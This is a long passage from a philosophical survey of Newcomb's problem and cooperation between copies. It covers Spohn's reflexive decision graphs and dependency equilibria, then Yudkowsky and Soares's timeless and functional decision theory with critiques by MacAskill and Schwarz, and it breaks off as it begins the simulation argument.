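Since 1977 Spohn had held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. How likely she is to take one box does not affect how good taking it would be. She first forms an intention from her desires and her beliefs about the world, and only then comes to believe that she will act on it. Isaac Levi summarized the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn's view implies that acts have no causes in an ordinary decision graph, since an arrow pointing to an act would require a probability for the act given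 its cause.

Reflexive graphs seem to break this rule, because in them decisions cause acts. Spohn also admits that people predict their own acts all the time, as when they expect to brush their teeth at bedtime. They also plan to make later acts depend on what they learn, but some of these plans are impossible to follow. A man who has lost his glasses can't follow the plan of looking in the fridge if he left them there and in his office if he left them there, because he doesn't know where he left them. Agents can make their acts depend only on things they know, and Spohn thinks an agent always knows her own view of her situation before she acts.

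He therefore adopts a condition of self-knowledge, which he credits to Eells. If d is the decision situation that the agent is actually in, then when she decides:

P(she is in d) = 1

The reflexive model can then assign probabilities to everything, including her acts, but she doesn't use the whole model to choose. The truncated reduction removes her certainty that she is in d and every probability that follows from it, including those of her present acts. It keeps the values of the outcomes and the probability of each prediction given each act, which are all she needs to work out which act is best. Because she doesn't need her belief about what she is going to do, Spohn can keep his old principle for the act she is deciding about now. He also avoids a circle, since her state of mind does not have to contain a complete model of itself.

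Removing that certainty matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem. If the agent remained certain that she had decided on one box, she would give the million the same probability whichever act she considered, and taking both boxes would look $1,000 better. Spohn's advice therefore requires her to compare her acts as though her decision were still open. That is reasonable if she is still deciding, but harder to justify if she decided long ago and is only now learning what she decided.

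### Committed without ever having reflected

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem nobody does, and the chooser may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn replies that she may already have decided when she starts deliberating. Perhaps her rationality had committed her to taking one box all along, and she discovers this by deliberating. The predictor could have noticed how consistently rational she was and filled the box accordingly.

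Spohn concedes that this "sounds strange" and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part. He compares such commitments to beliefs. Most people believe that no polar bears live in Africa, though they have never considered the question. Similarly, he says, people who reflect on what to do often find that they had already decided.

The comparison works for easy questions. A woman who has never thought about selling her dog for $50 may well find, when someone makes the offer, that her mind was already made up. Newcomb's problem is different, since thoughtful people reach opposite answers and sometimes switch. Spohn himself switched. If a predictor had examined him in 1980, when he firmly believed in taking both boxes, it would presumably have left the opaque box empty. Either he was committed to taking both boxes then, which means that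 being a careful causalist does not by itself commit someone to taking one box, or he was secretly committed to one box while arguing for two.

Neal's objection that people can reconsider is strongest here. He thinks choosers in Newcomb's problem must be free to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes, in an everyday sense of "free" that is compatible with determinism. He also dismisses Slezak's proposal for a predictor that detects choices from brain activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the chooser becomes aware of them. This predictor would fit Spohn's graph exactly, because the decision would cause both the prediction and the act. But Neal thinks it ridiculous to leave the chooser less than half a second to think, so he would say that cases where Spohn's graph clearly applies are not Newcomb's problem.

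In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who are also one-boxers, try to repair the weak point by suggesting that a decision is an extended process, not a momentary event. The common cause is then the first stage of a process that ends when the player takes one box or two. She may change her mind several times along the way, and the predictor can foresee this. They compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the shot. Yet a golfer who tries to protect a sore shoulder by stopping as soon as she has hit the ball will keep hitting bad shots, because nobody can perform the first half of a good swing on its own. They agree that if the player falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never examined takes her place, the friend should take both boxes.

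This removes the strange idea that someone could make a complete decision without noticing, but it weakens the causal argument. If the early stage is only a disposition that later thinking may overturn, it looks like Eells's earlier factor, and a causalist will hold it fixed when she makes her final choice. Viger and colleagues say that the final choice reveals what kind of person the player is and does not cause the million to be there. They also apply their account to predictions made in the remote past, when only the end of the causal chain runs through the player's mind. The golfer fails because her body can't stop in time without spoiling the shot. A golfer who could stop after a perfect first half should do so, and a two-boxer thinks the chooser is like that golfer.

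### Nothing left to decide

If the agent decided before the prediction, it is unclear what she has left to decide when she reaches the boxes. She may go through the steps of deliberating, but on Spohn's account she can only discover what she has already decided. If she can still decide either way, her decision comes too late to influence the prediction, and under CDT she should take both boxes. Spohn needs a single decision that causes the prediction and can still be guided by her reasoning at the boxes.

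Spohn could say that decision theory evaluates the early decision, not the movement in front of the boxes. CDT would then approve of a standing commitment to taking one box because of its effects, which is close to what orthodox causalists already accept about useful dispositions. Spohn goes further by denying that a committed agent faces a new choice that CDT could judge separately. He does not say what rule should govern an agent who makes several decisions at different times, and he thinks nobody knows. His graphs of Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle avoid that question because each contains only one decision, but his critics dispute that there is only one decision in these cases.

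In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn by reaching one-boxing in a way he considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. He adds links called *epistemic contours* to the causal graph to represent non-causal knowledge. In his doctoral thesis, such a link joins variables whose values determine each other, and setting one also sets the other. A link like this between a choice and a prediction would not require an early decision. But a strict causalist judges acts only by their effects, so she would want to know why a non-causal link should count.

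### A decision that someone copies

Spohn's graph fits copying better than prediction, because copying a program also copies its decision, which a predictor would have to detect. If a program decides on Monday to cooperate and someone copies it on Tuesday, the copy inherits the decision, which then causes both acts on Wednesday, as a binding commitment would. The program doesn't have to sign a contract or take any other special step on Monday, provided that it really has decided and won't reconsider.

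If the program first considers the game on Wednesday, the original and the copy each make their own decision. The two decisions must match, but neither causes the other. Both result from the program's state before it was copied, and that state has the same role as Eells's earlier factor. A causalist comparing her possible decisions will therefore hold her copy's decision fixed and defect.

Spohn might answer that the program was already committed on Tuesday, because its state then and Wednesday's inputs together determine what it will do. But that is true of everything a deterministic program does. A state that will lead to a decision is not yet a decision, just as a gene that leads to a desire to smoke is not a desire to smoke. If Spohn counted every such state as an early decision, he would have to treat the gene the same way, and he could no longer say that a smoker who has the gene may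 smoke.

The agent may also be unsure whether she made her decision before the copying. A chance above 0.1% that she did doesn't justify cooperating, although the same threshold applied to the agent who was rewriting her own rule. Here the possible gain arises only if she has already decided, so her present deliberation can't secure it. If the choice is still hers to make, defecting earns her $1,000 more.

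The graph for Newcomb's problem therefore supports cooperation between copies who inherited their decision, but not between copies who each have to make one. Spohn had argued in 2003 that two separate players can also rationally cooperate, but he introduced a new kind of equilibrium to do so.

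## Cooperation between two players as a dependency equilibrium

A predictor in Newcomb's problem only wants to be right, but a second player wants money. Suppose Bob decides early to cooperate in the donation game, and Ann can read his decision before she chooses. She will defect and collect $1,001,000, so deciding early doesn't benefit him. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) therefore makes each player both a chooser and the other's predictor, so a decision to cooperate can respond to the partner's decision as well as influence it.

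Spohn became interested in the one-shot game because of repeated ones. If two players know they will play the donation game exactly 100 times, they can reason backward from the end. They will defect in the last round, so cooperating in round 99 cannot earn them anything later, and they will defect then too, and so on back to the start. Each finishes with $100,000 instead of $100 million. Spohn thinks this result refutes the theory of rationality behind it. The argument starts from the last round, which is a one-shot game, so he tries to show that cooperation can be rational there.

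### Defining the equilibrium

Let P be a joint probability distribution over the players' acts, so that it gives a probability to every pair of an act a by Ann and an act b by Bob. The value of a for Ann is her expected utility conditional on a:

V(a) = sum over b of P(b given a) × u(a and b)

P is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for both Ann and Bob, every act with positive probability has the highest V of all the acts open to that player. The probabilities represent what the players believe about each other, and neither player randomizes.

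In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are probabilistically independent and neither player could do better by changing only her own. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a pair of acts from a joint distribution and tells each player only her own act, and neither can gain by disobeying. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of either kind in the prisoner's dilemma. If a mediator told both players to cooperate, Ann would expect $1,000,000 from obeying and $1,001,000 from disobeying, because Bob already has his instruction. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, the probability of Bob's act may vary with Ann's.

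The definition leaves V undefined for acts with zero probability. If Ann is certain to cooperate, for example, the probability of Bob's act given that she defects is zero divided by zero. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that converges to P. Each distribution gives every pair of acts positive probability, so V is defined for every act. P is a dependency equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, the values of the acts with positive probability in P approach limits at least as high as those of the alternatives.

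### Two equilibria in the donation game

To test mutual cooperation, let both players defect with a small probability ε, let each of the two mismatched pairs have probability ε², and let both cooperate otherwise. When ε is 1%, cooperating is worth about $999,899 to Ann and defecting about $10,901. When ε is 0.1%, the values are about $999,999 and $1,999. As ε shrinks to zero they approach these limits:

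V(cooperate) = $1,000,000

V(defect) = $1,000

Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. If each player cooperates with probability ε, independently of the other, then V(cooperate) is ε × $1,000,000, which approaches zero as ε does, and V(defect) is $1,000 more. Every Nash equilibrium is likewise a dependency equilibrium, because independent acts are a special case of dependent ones.

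Mutual defection counts as a dependency equilibrium only because we may choose a sequence of distributions in which the acts are independent. Suppose the players instead match in every distribution of the sequence, so that on the rare occasions when Ann cooperates, Bob does too. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 however rare it is, and mutual defection is not an equilibrium. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later and more mathematical paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also gives a version of the definition without sequences, in which the players have conditional probabilities even for acts they are certain not to perform. The concept in general permits cooperation without requiring it, but if a player is sure that her exact copy would match her whatever she did, mutual cooperation is the only dependency equilibrium in the donation game.

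Both acts can also have positive probability in equilibrium. The two acts must then have equal value, so Bob must be exactly 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate if Ann does than if she doesn't. For example, if each cooperates half the time, Bob cooperates with probability 50.05% if Ann does and 49.95% if she doesn't, and either act is worth $500,500 to her. Any stronger correlation makes cooperating better, in line with Lewis's threshold of 0.5005.

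Dependency equilibria can be much worse than mutual defection is in the donation game. Spohn and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, she expects nothing from either act and has no reason to prefer one, so the players are in equilibrium. But in any dependency equilibrium, each player expects at least as much as she could secure for herself whatever the other did, which is $1,000 in the donation game. Ann therefore cannot be the lone cooperator in an equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. They leave open how players should choose among equilibria.

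In 2003 Spohn made a stronger claim: fully rational players must be in the best equilibrium, because only there does each maximize conditional expected utility. That does not follow, since players who believe their acts are independent also maximize it when they defect. Later in the same paper, in a dialogue with an imaginary opponent, Spohn retreats to the claim that cooperation is one rational option. The opponent suspects that the players are choosing their beliefs for the sake of the payoff. Spohn replies that they simply believe in each other's rationality, but this belief is a reason to cooperate only if rational players already cooperate.

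Some philosophers had offered a shorter argument from the mirror principle, that people in the same situation act alike. If so, the players must either both cooperate or both defect, and they prefer that both cooperate. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because it ignores causation and because mutual defection also satisfies the principle. Economists have called similar reasoning about strangers a cognitive error. For exact copies, the belief that both will act alike is true, so the remaining question is whether a causal decision theorist may use it as a reason to cooperate.

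### What links the two decisions

Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense. They seemed to need a causal loop in which Ann's act influences Bob's and his influences hers. His later solution moves the connection from the acts to the decisions. In his graph, an arrow runs from each player's decision node to that player's act, and a double-headed arrow joins the two decision nodes, with no arrow between the acts.

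Causal graphs do not normally allow double-headed arrows, so he explains that each decision node is extended in time. Influence can pass from Ann's state of mind to Bob's and back before either acts, without any event causing itself. He says the two decisions become "entangled", a word he borrows from quantum physics only as a comparison.

If the decisions influence each other in this way, a causalist has no objection. Ann's decision then has an ordinary effect on Bob's, and since the million is a thousand times the thousand, cooperating is worthwhile if it raises his probability of cooperating by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the prisoners sit in separate cells, and Spohn doesn't say what would carry the influence between them. He grants that one may draw the graph without the double arrow, and that mutual defection is then the only rational solution, but he thinks the players can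 regard their decisions as entangled even if they never communicate.

The later paper gives a more ordinary explanation. The two prisoners have committed crimes together for years and have had plenty of time to form connected beliefs, which they need not give up when the police separate them. Spohn and colleagues also describe how players might learn such beliefs by recording which pairs of acts occurred in past rounds, rather than only what their partner did. Two exact copies who kept that record would find only matching pairs.

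The imaginary opponent then asks why a prisoner who finds herself entangled with her partner shouldn't break free and defect. Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all". In the toxin puzzle, someone who abandons a commitment loses the reward because the scanner would have detected the weakness, whereas a prisoner who abandons hers seems to harm only her partner. He suggests that some joint commitments may be irrational for either party to violate, but he doesn't develop the idea. In 2007 Spohn leaves the choice to the players, who can defect by giving up the entanglement or cooperate by preserving it. A player facing an exact copy can't break the entanglement alone, since the copy will do the same, but that alone doesn't make the copy's defection an effect of hers.

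### Whether the rule is evidential

V is EDT's formula, so a causalist may suspect that Spohn has adopted EDT and applied it twice. He answers that decision theorists of all kinds can maximize conditional expected utility, and that they disagree about which conditional probabilities to use. In an ordinary causal graph, where nothing causes the agent's act, everything the act doesn't influence is also probabilistically independent of it, so the rule gives the causalist verdict. It recommends cooperation only if the graph contains a further dependence between the acts that comes from the agent's own decision. Spohn uses the same condition to allow the person with the smoking gene to smoke.

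This is a good defense of the verdict when the graph is right, but a dependency equilibrium is defined only in terms of probabilities and payoffs, not the graph. Two acts may match perfectly because one decision causes both, or because some earlier event causes two separate decisions. The joint distribution can be identical in the two cases, and mutual cooperation is then a dependency equilibrium in both, but a causalist should treat them differently. Showing that cooperation is a dependency equilibrium therefore doesn't show that CDT allows it, so the argument has to rest on the causal structure.

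The later paper relaxes that account. Spohn and colleagues argue that game theorists commit a fallacy when they infer that acts are probabilistically independent because neither causes the other, since a common cause can correlate them. They are right, and two identical programs are one of the clearest examples. However, a causalist can accept the correlation and still ignore it when she compares her acts, as she does in the smoking lesion problem, where a common cause links smoking to cancer. Persuading her would require the stricter condition that her own decision is the common cause.

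Their main result about rational players doesn't help here either. If the players know the game, each other's correlated beliefs and each other's rationality, and know that the others know these things, their beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. But the theorem defines rationality as maximizing conditional expected utility, and a causalist disputes that definition when the probabilities reflect more than her influence. Spohn and colleagues themselves say that dependency equilibria correspond naturally to EDT, as Nash equilibria do to CDT. They hope to satisfy causalists by explaining where correlated beliefs come from, and take no side between the two theories.

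### One decision node or two

For an exact copy, the argument depends on when the decision happens. If a program decides on Monday and someone copies it on Tuesday, the causal graph has one decision node, with an arrow to each program's act on Wednesday. Spohn's formal conditions allow this, since a decision may cause several acts, as well as events that the agent doesn't regard as her own acts. For each program, the other's act plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Judged by its effects, deciding to cooperate is worth $1,000,000, and deciding to defect is worth $1,000.

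This graph also removes the apparent loop. If we leave out Monday's decision, each program's act seems to depend on the other's, but both dependencies result from that earlier decision. Mutual cooperation is then a dependency equilibrium with an ordinary causal explanation, which doesn't require any influence between the programs after the copying.

If the programs first hear of the game on Wednesday, the graph has two decision nodes with a shared past and resembles Eells's. We can't add a double arrow, because not even light can travel between the programs in time. Spohn's truncated reduction leaves the two acts independent, and mutual defection is the only dependency equilibrium between independent acts in the donation game. His own method therefore gives the orthodox result, even though the two programs are certain to match.

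He might reply that the decision is a long process that began before the copy was made, but a causalist will hold fixed whatever the copy has already inherited and consider only what her own deliberation can still change.

A better reply uses Spohn's account of being decided, on which someone is decided on an act if her beliefs and desires already make it optimal, whether or not she has gone through any process of deciding. Perhaps on Tuesday the program was already decided on cooperating, so that there was only ever one decision node. But if there are two nodes, defecting is optimal and the program was not decided on cooperating, whereas if there is one, cooperating is optimal and the program was already decided on it. Each description is internally consistent, so we can't use Spohn's account to determine which is correct.

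Spohn would break the tie by letting the agent choose when to decide. Deciding early is worth more, so a rational agent decides early. This works for a program that knows on Monday that it may face the game. A program that first hears of the game on Wednesday can't choose to have decided before Tuesday, because no choice on Wednesday has effects on Tuesday. If it merely *describes* itself as having decided early because that description has a larger payoff, it is making the kind of repair that a causalist should reject.

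The later paper offers another solution, which is to judge the whole pattern of the players' states of mind. Spohn and colleagues imagine a probability distribution over these states and a fixed rule that assigns the rational act to each. The pattern is stable if no player has any chance of being in a state with less than the highest conditional expected utility. For exact copies, whose states always match, a pattern of cooperative states is stable and one that sometimes leads to defection is not. Two copies could well be glad to belong to the cooperative pattern, but on Wednesday neither can choose it, and each would still gain $1,000 by defecting, given the other's state.

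If we count decisions as events in particular places, copies who decide separately therefore have two decision nodes. To use a single node, we would have to make both acts depend on something that isn't an event, such as the abstract procedure that both programs carry out.

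## Treating the shared decision procedure as the cause of both choices

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives the abstract procedure its own node in an otherwise ordinary causal graph. The agent chooses what the procedure will output, and both programs act on that output. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a 2006 book by Gary Drescher as an earlier source for this kind of view. An abstract procedure isn't located in time, so whether anyone decided before the copying no longer matters, and programs that first learn of the donation game on Wednesday, after the copying, can also cooperate.

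### A node for a computation

Yudkowsky's case for the extra node starts with two hypothetical calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen, but she is sure the screens will match.

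An ordinary causal graph can't represent those beliefs. It can include the factory that built both calculators as a common cause, but she already knows the exact physical state of each machine, so learning more about the factory wouldn't change her predictions. The graph therefore treats the screens as independent, with a 25% chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second. At those odds, a ticket paying $100 for that mismatch would be worth $25, yet Yudkowsky expects nobody would pay ten cents for it.

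He repairs the graph by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node stands for a *computation*, a method together with its inputs, because multiplication has no single answer until its inputs are specified. The observer can learn the node's value only by looking at something it points to, such as one of the screens.

### Setting the node in the donation game

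A program's decision is also the result of a computation, and an exact copy runs the same one. Yudkowsky's method for the donation game has four steps:

1. Add a node for the output of the decision procedure, given Wednesday's inputs.
2. Draw an arrow from that node to each program's physical act, and arrows from the two acts to the payoffs.
3. Set the node to "cooperate", follow the arrows and work out the agent's payoff, then do the same for "defect".
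4. Output whichever act gave the higher payoff.

The results are:

U(procedure outputs "cooperate") = $1,000,000

U(procedure outputs "defect") = $1,000

A causal decision theorist can use the same graph, but she sets the node for her own act. No arrow runs from that node to the copy's act, so defecting still earns her $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the same step in functional decision theory (FDT). They introduce it with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, which has the payoffs of the donation game. The twins sit in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. An FDT agent thinks that if this very course of reasoning ends in cooperation, both twins will cooperate, so she lets it end there. The two rules differ in the variable they set:

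CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Procedure = a))

Here E is expected value, V is the value of the outcome, and "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a variable from outside and recalculating only what lies downstream of it. "Procedure" is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her beliefs and her graph. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of a procedure change together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines, whereas under CDT, only dependence that runs through the physical workings of the universe counts.

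The instances need not be perfectly reliable. Suppose a hardware fault makes the copy do the opposite of what the procedure outputs with probability e, while the agent's own hardware always works:

U(procedure outputs "cooperate") = (1 − e) × $1,000,000

U(procedure outputs "defect") = $1,000 + e × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better as long as e is below 49.95%, which is Lewis's threshold again.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. But the relation can also hold without shared history. Humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe might each discover arithmetic and build calculators that agree. By the same reasoning, an agent should cooperate with an identical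 program that arose independently of her. Neither a commitment nor Spohn's graph could justify cooperating in that case.

### The gene and the procedure it selects

A gene that causes both smoking and cancer is also a common cause, so defenders of the theory have to explain why it doesn't imply that people should stop smoking. Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum, because smoking does cause cancer. In his example, a gene makes people both prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Chewing is therefore evidence of having the gene, but it slightly lowers the risk of dying from an abscess whether or not a person has it. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't chew. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%.

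In Yudkowsky's graph, the gene determines which of two decision procedures a person runs. Setting a procedure's output changes the behavior of everyone who runs it, but not who has the gene. If the carriers' procedure output "don't chew", all the carriers would give up gum and more of them would die. Avoiding gum would also stop being a sign that someone lacked the gene. The agent should therefore chew.

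Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking lesion in the same way. The lesion gives people a taste for smoking and hence a different version of the procedure. Let p be the agent's credence that she has the lesion, and therefore that this version controls her act. Smoking is then worth p × $1,000 more than refraining, because her risk of cancer is the same in both calculations. Unlike the copy's act, this risk does not vary with the procedure's output, because the copy runs the procedure and a tumor does not.

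The smoking example requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, so Yudkowsky and Soares also use a case without that defect. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house is infested and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so EDT tells her to pay. FDT compares the outputs of her procedure. With a prior chance t of termites, the expected losses are:

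Loss if the procedure pays = t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Loss if the procedure refuses = t × $1,000,000

The output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so she should refuse. CDT also recommends refusing. FDT therefore differs from EDT, even though the two give the same figures for the donation game.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between lesions and predictors. He imagines a physical process that inclines people to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also puts money in that box. FDT should treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. But if somebody sees that the process will produce a one-boxer and puts the money in the box for that reason, FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. If we make this person gradually less intelligent, until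 they barely understand what they are doing, the advice must switch back at some point, and any such point looks arbitrary. An exact copy is at the clear end of this range because it runs the whole procedure, so MacAskill's objection is stronger against FDT's account of Newcomb's problem than against its account of copies.

### Whether the arrows are causal

Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT as "a cousin of CDT", since both theories involve working out what would follow from an intervention. Cooper and colleagues call arguments of this type "causalist, or perhaps pseudo-causalist". The second label seems more accurate, because the output of an abstract procedure isn't an event. Like the product of 678 and 987, it has no location, and no signal passes from it to either program. By contrast, a decision in Spohn's reflexive graphs is a state of mind that causes acts by ordinary physical means.

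In Yudkowsky's graph, the node for the shared computation represents our uncertainty about its output, which behaves *as if* it were uncertainty about a cause. He denies that computations float somewhere in space and act on calculator screens. This makes his graph easier to accept but gives a causal decision theorist less reason to choose by it. She can use the extra node to predict her copy, just as she would use it to predict what two calculators doing the same sum will display, and still treat only her own act as up to her when she deliberates. Yudkowsky himself says that someone may accept his diagrams without accepting his rule for choosing.

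He argues that causalists treat themselves as a special case. A causalist who watches other people play Newcomb's problem infers what is in the box from what they choose, but she sets that inference aside when she makes her own choice. She can reply that she distinguishes predictions from effects in the same way for everyone, and would set the inference aside for anyone if the question were what their act *causes*. For example, if an outside force pressed a stranger's "cooperate" button, the stranger's copy would still do whatever it was going to do.

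Yudkowsky also thinks that the payoffs his theory predicts are easier to test. A causalist who expects her copy to defect expects almost nothing from cooperating, but if she cooperated once out of curiosity, she would receive a million dollars, as timeless decision theory predicts. EDT predicts the same payoff, though, so the experiment can't show that her choice causes the million.

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT defines an act's expected value by what would happen if the agent performed it. Their formula therefore recommends cooperating if it is true that her copy *would* cooperate if she did. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that FDT would then be a special case of CDT, but that its defenders would have to argue for the conditional. He thinks that in Newcomb's problem, an agent facing an empty box would naturally say that she would get nothing if she took only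 that box. He grants that a very reliable predictor can make another reading available, on which a different choice would have meant a different prediction. An exact copy presumably makes that reading more natural still. But causalists normally exclude it because it involves reasoning backward from an act to its causes. The same reasoning would allow a smoker to say that if she refrained, she would not have the lesion.

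Schwarz adds that FDT can't in general be a special case of CDT. FDT tells a blackmail victim to refuse to pay because, if her decision procedure recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have left her alone. But if he had left her alone, she would have had no demand to refuse, so this can't be what would happen if she refused, which is what CDT considers. MacAskill gives a more extreme example, in which a woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that she would take the right one. FDT tells her to take the left box because agents whose procedure recommends left almost never find a bomb there, while those whose procedure recommends right always pay $100.

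Such verdicts make FDT hard to believe, but they depend on a part of the theory that the case for cooperating doesn't need. Yudkowsky and Soares change CDT in two ways. Their agent sets the procedure instead of the act, and when she observes something, she changes which node she sets without updating her beliefs about the situation. A theory with only the first change would let the woman take account of the bomb she can see. It would still recommend cooperating in the donation game, where neither program sees what the other has done. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides have different aims.

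### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Suppose the procedure outputs "defect". The claim that it outputs "cooperate" on the same inputs is then false in every possible world, just as 678 × 987 = 669,168 is. The agent must still suppose that claim when she sets the node to "cooperate". Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a good theory of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

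Schwarz explains that the problem is serious because when mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if a procedure that in fact defects were to cooperate, the copy would both cooperate and defect. An agent who supposes that this procedure cooperates while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether the procedure's answers to other problems should change too. MacAskill says that when he imagines the nearest world where a simple sum has a different answer, the laws of nature fail as well, leaving a world with no atoms and no value.

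Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be a necessary truth. An FDT agent needs only a small part of this ability, since she has to consider only how other things depend on her own procedure. Yudkowsky adds that while she is deliberating, she doesn't know which output is impossible. She does know that one computation can't have two outputs, so he thinks she may imagine both programs cooperating or both defecting, but not one of each.

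That reply shows that her suppositions need not look contradictory to her, but it doesn't explain what it means to set the node. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a sum can ask what is likely given that the answer is 669,168, but that is conditioning, which is EDT's method. To evaluate an intervention, she has to work out what would have been the case if the procedure had output something it doesn't, and her ignorance doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that conditions on logical claims, but they have no definition of conditional probability that works when the claims are false. They therefore assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on her procedure, and they say that finding a way to construct such graphs may be the largest open problem for the theory. For exact copies the graph seems easy to draw, since we know that both run the procedure.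 But drawing the arrow to the copy's act and then setting the procedure assumes that the agent may treat that act as varying with her choice, which a causalist disputes.

Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose something false but possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which she imagines deciding by a different procedure. They concluded that this is no easier, because she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual procedure treats it as if it behaved like the new one. Copies raise the same difficulty. If she imagines being a different kind of program, her copy might be different too, but only if she imagines a change in what they both came from. If she imagines a change in herself alone, the copy stays as it is and she should defect.

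### Which systems run the same procedure

MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that differs from an ordinary one only in showing a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of every answer, but if the local convention is reversed, the two calculators compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, and that FDT's advice is therefore arbitrary too. On a loose enough interpretation, some part of the US economy might be running the agent's procedure, and she would then have to imagine it changing along with her decision.

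This objection largely doesn't apply to exact copies. Their internal states match part by part, so any interpretation on which one runs a certain procedure applies equally to the other. Proponents would still need to exclude the economy, perhaps by requiring a natural interpretation, but the agent wouldn't have to decide whether her copy counts as running the same procedure.

If one copy of the program sees green walls and the other sees blue ones, their inputs differ, so strictly speaking they perform different computations. Yudkowsky still expects them to choose alike, because the color has no bearing on the choice, and he would leave it out when describing the computation. That is sensible, but it relies on judging which differences are relevant, and people may disagree about harder cases.

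Uncertainty about whether the other program runs the agent's procedure would rarely change the advice. Let s be her credence that it does, and suppose that its choice is otherwise independent of hers. Cooperating is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than defecting, so she should cooperate whenever s is above 0.1%. MacAskill's objection is harder to answer, because if there is no fact about whether the two procedures are the same, she has nothing to assign the credence s to.

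Soares also addresses the worry that it would be magical for a person to control what someone else does light-years away. He answers that the control belongs to her decision procedure, which is a small part of her, rather than to the person herself. The procedure controls the future of every place where something runs it. Two people who work through the same simple game may make the same choice because they do the same calculation, though neither controls the other. If they each drew a picture to make a child laugh, the pictures would differ, because drawing involves much more of each person. He makes an exception for exact copies of a whole mind, where he thinks "you" refers to both copies and there is no further fact about which one is you.

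This answer makes the influence less mysterious, since each instance affects only what comes after it. But CDT tells an agent to consider what *she* can bring about. If she is just one of the two programs, the copy's act doesn't become one of her effects just because her procedure also runs elsewhere. If she is both programs, she performs both acts and ordinary causation is enough. But then it is unclear what it would mean for her to be indexically selfish, because on Soares's view there is no fact about which copy she is until the two receive different inputs.

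## Newcomb's problem when the chooser might be the predictor's simulation

Spohn and Yudkowsky both try to extend what an agent controls when she chooses. The simulation argument leaves her control as it was and questions whether she knows who she is. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, arrived at the argument independently. It has six steps:

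1. A predictor that is almost never wrong must run a detailed simulation of the chooser.
2. The simulation has experiences like the chooser's own.
3. So someone deliberating about the boxes can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation.
4. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.
5. Whichever she is, she wants the real chooser to have the money.
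6. So CDT recommends taking only the opaque box, unless she is almost certain that she is real.

Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. He finds it strange that philosophers so often imagined predicting people by simulation, as Lewis did with his replica of the prisoner, without noticing that the chooser might be the simulation.

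### Why a very accurate predictor might need a simulation

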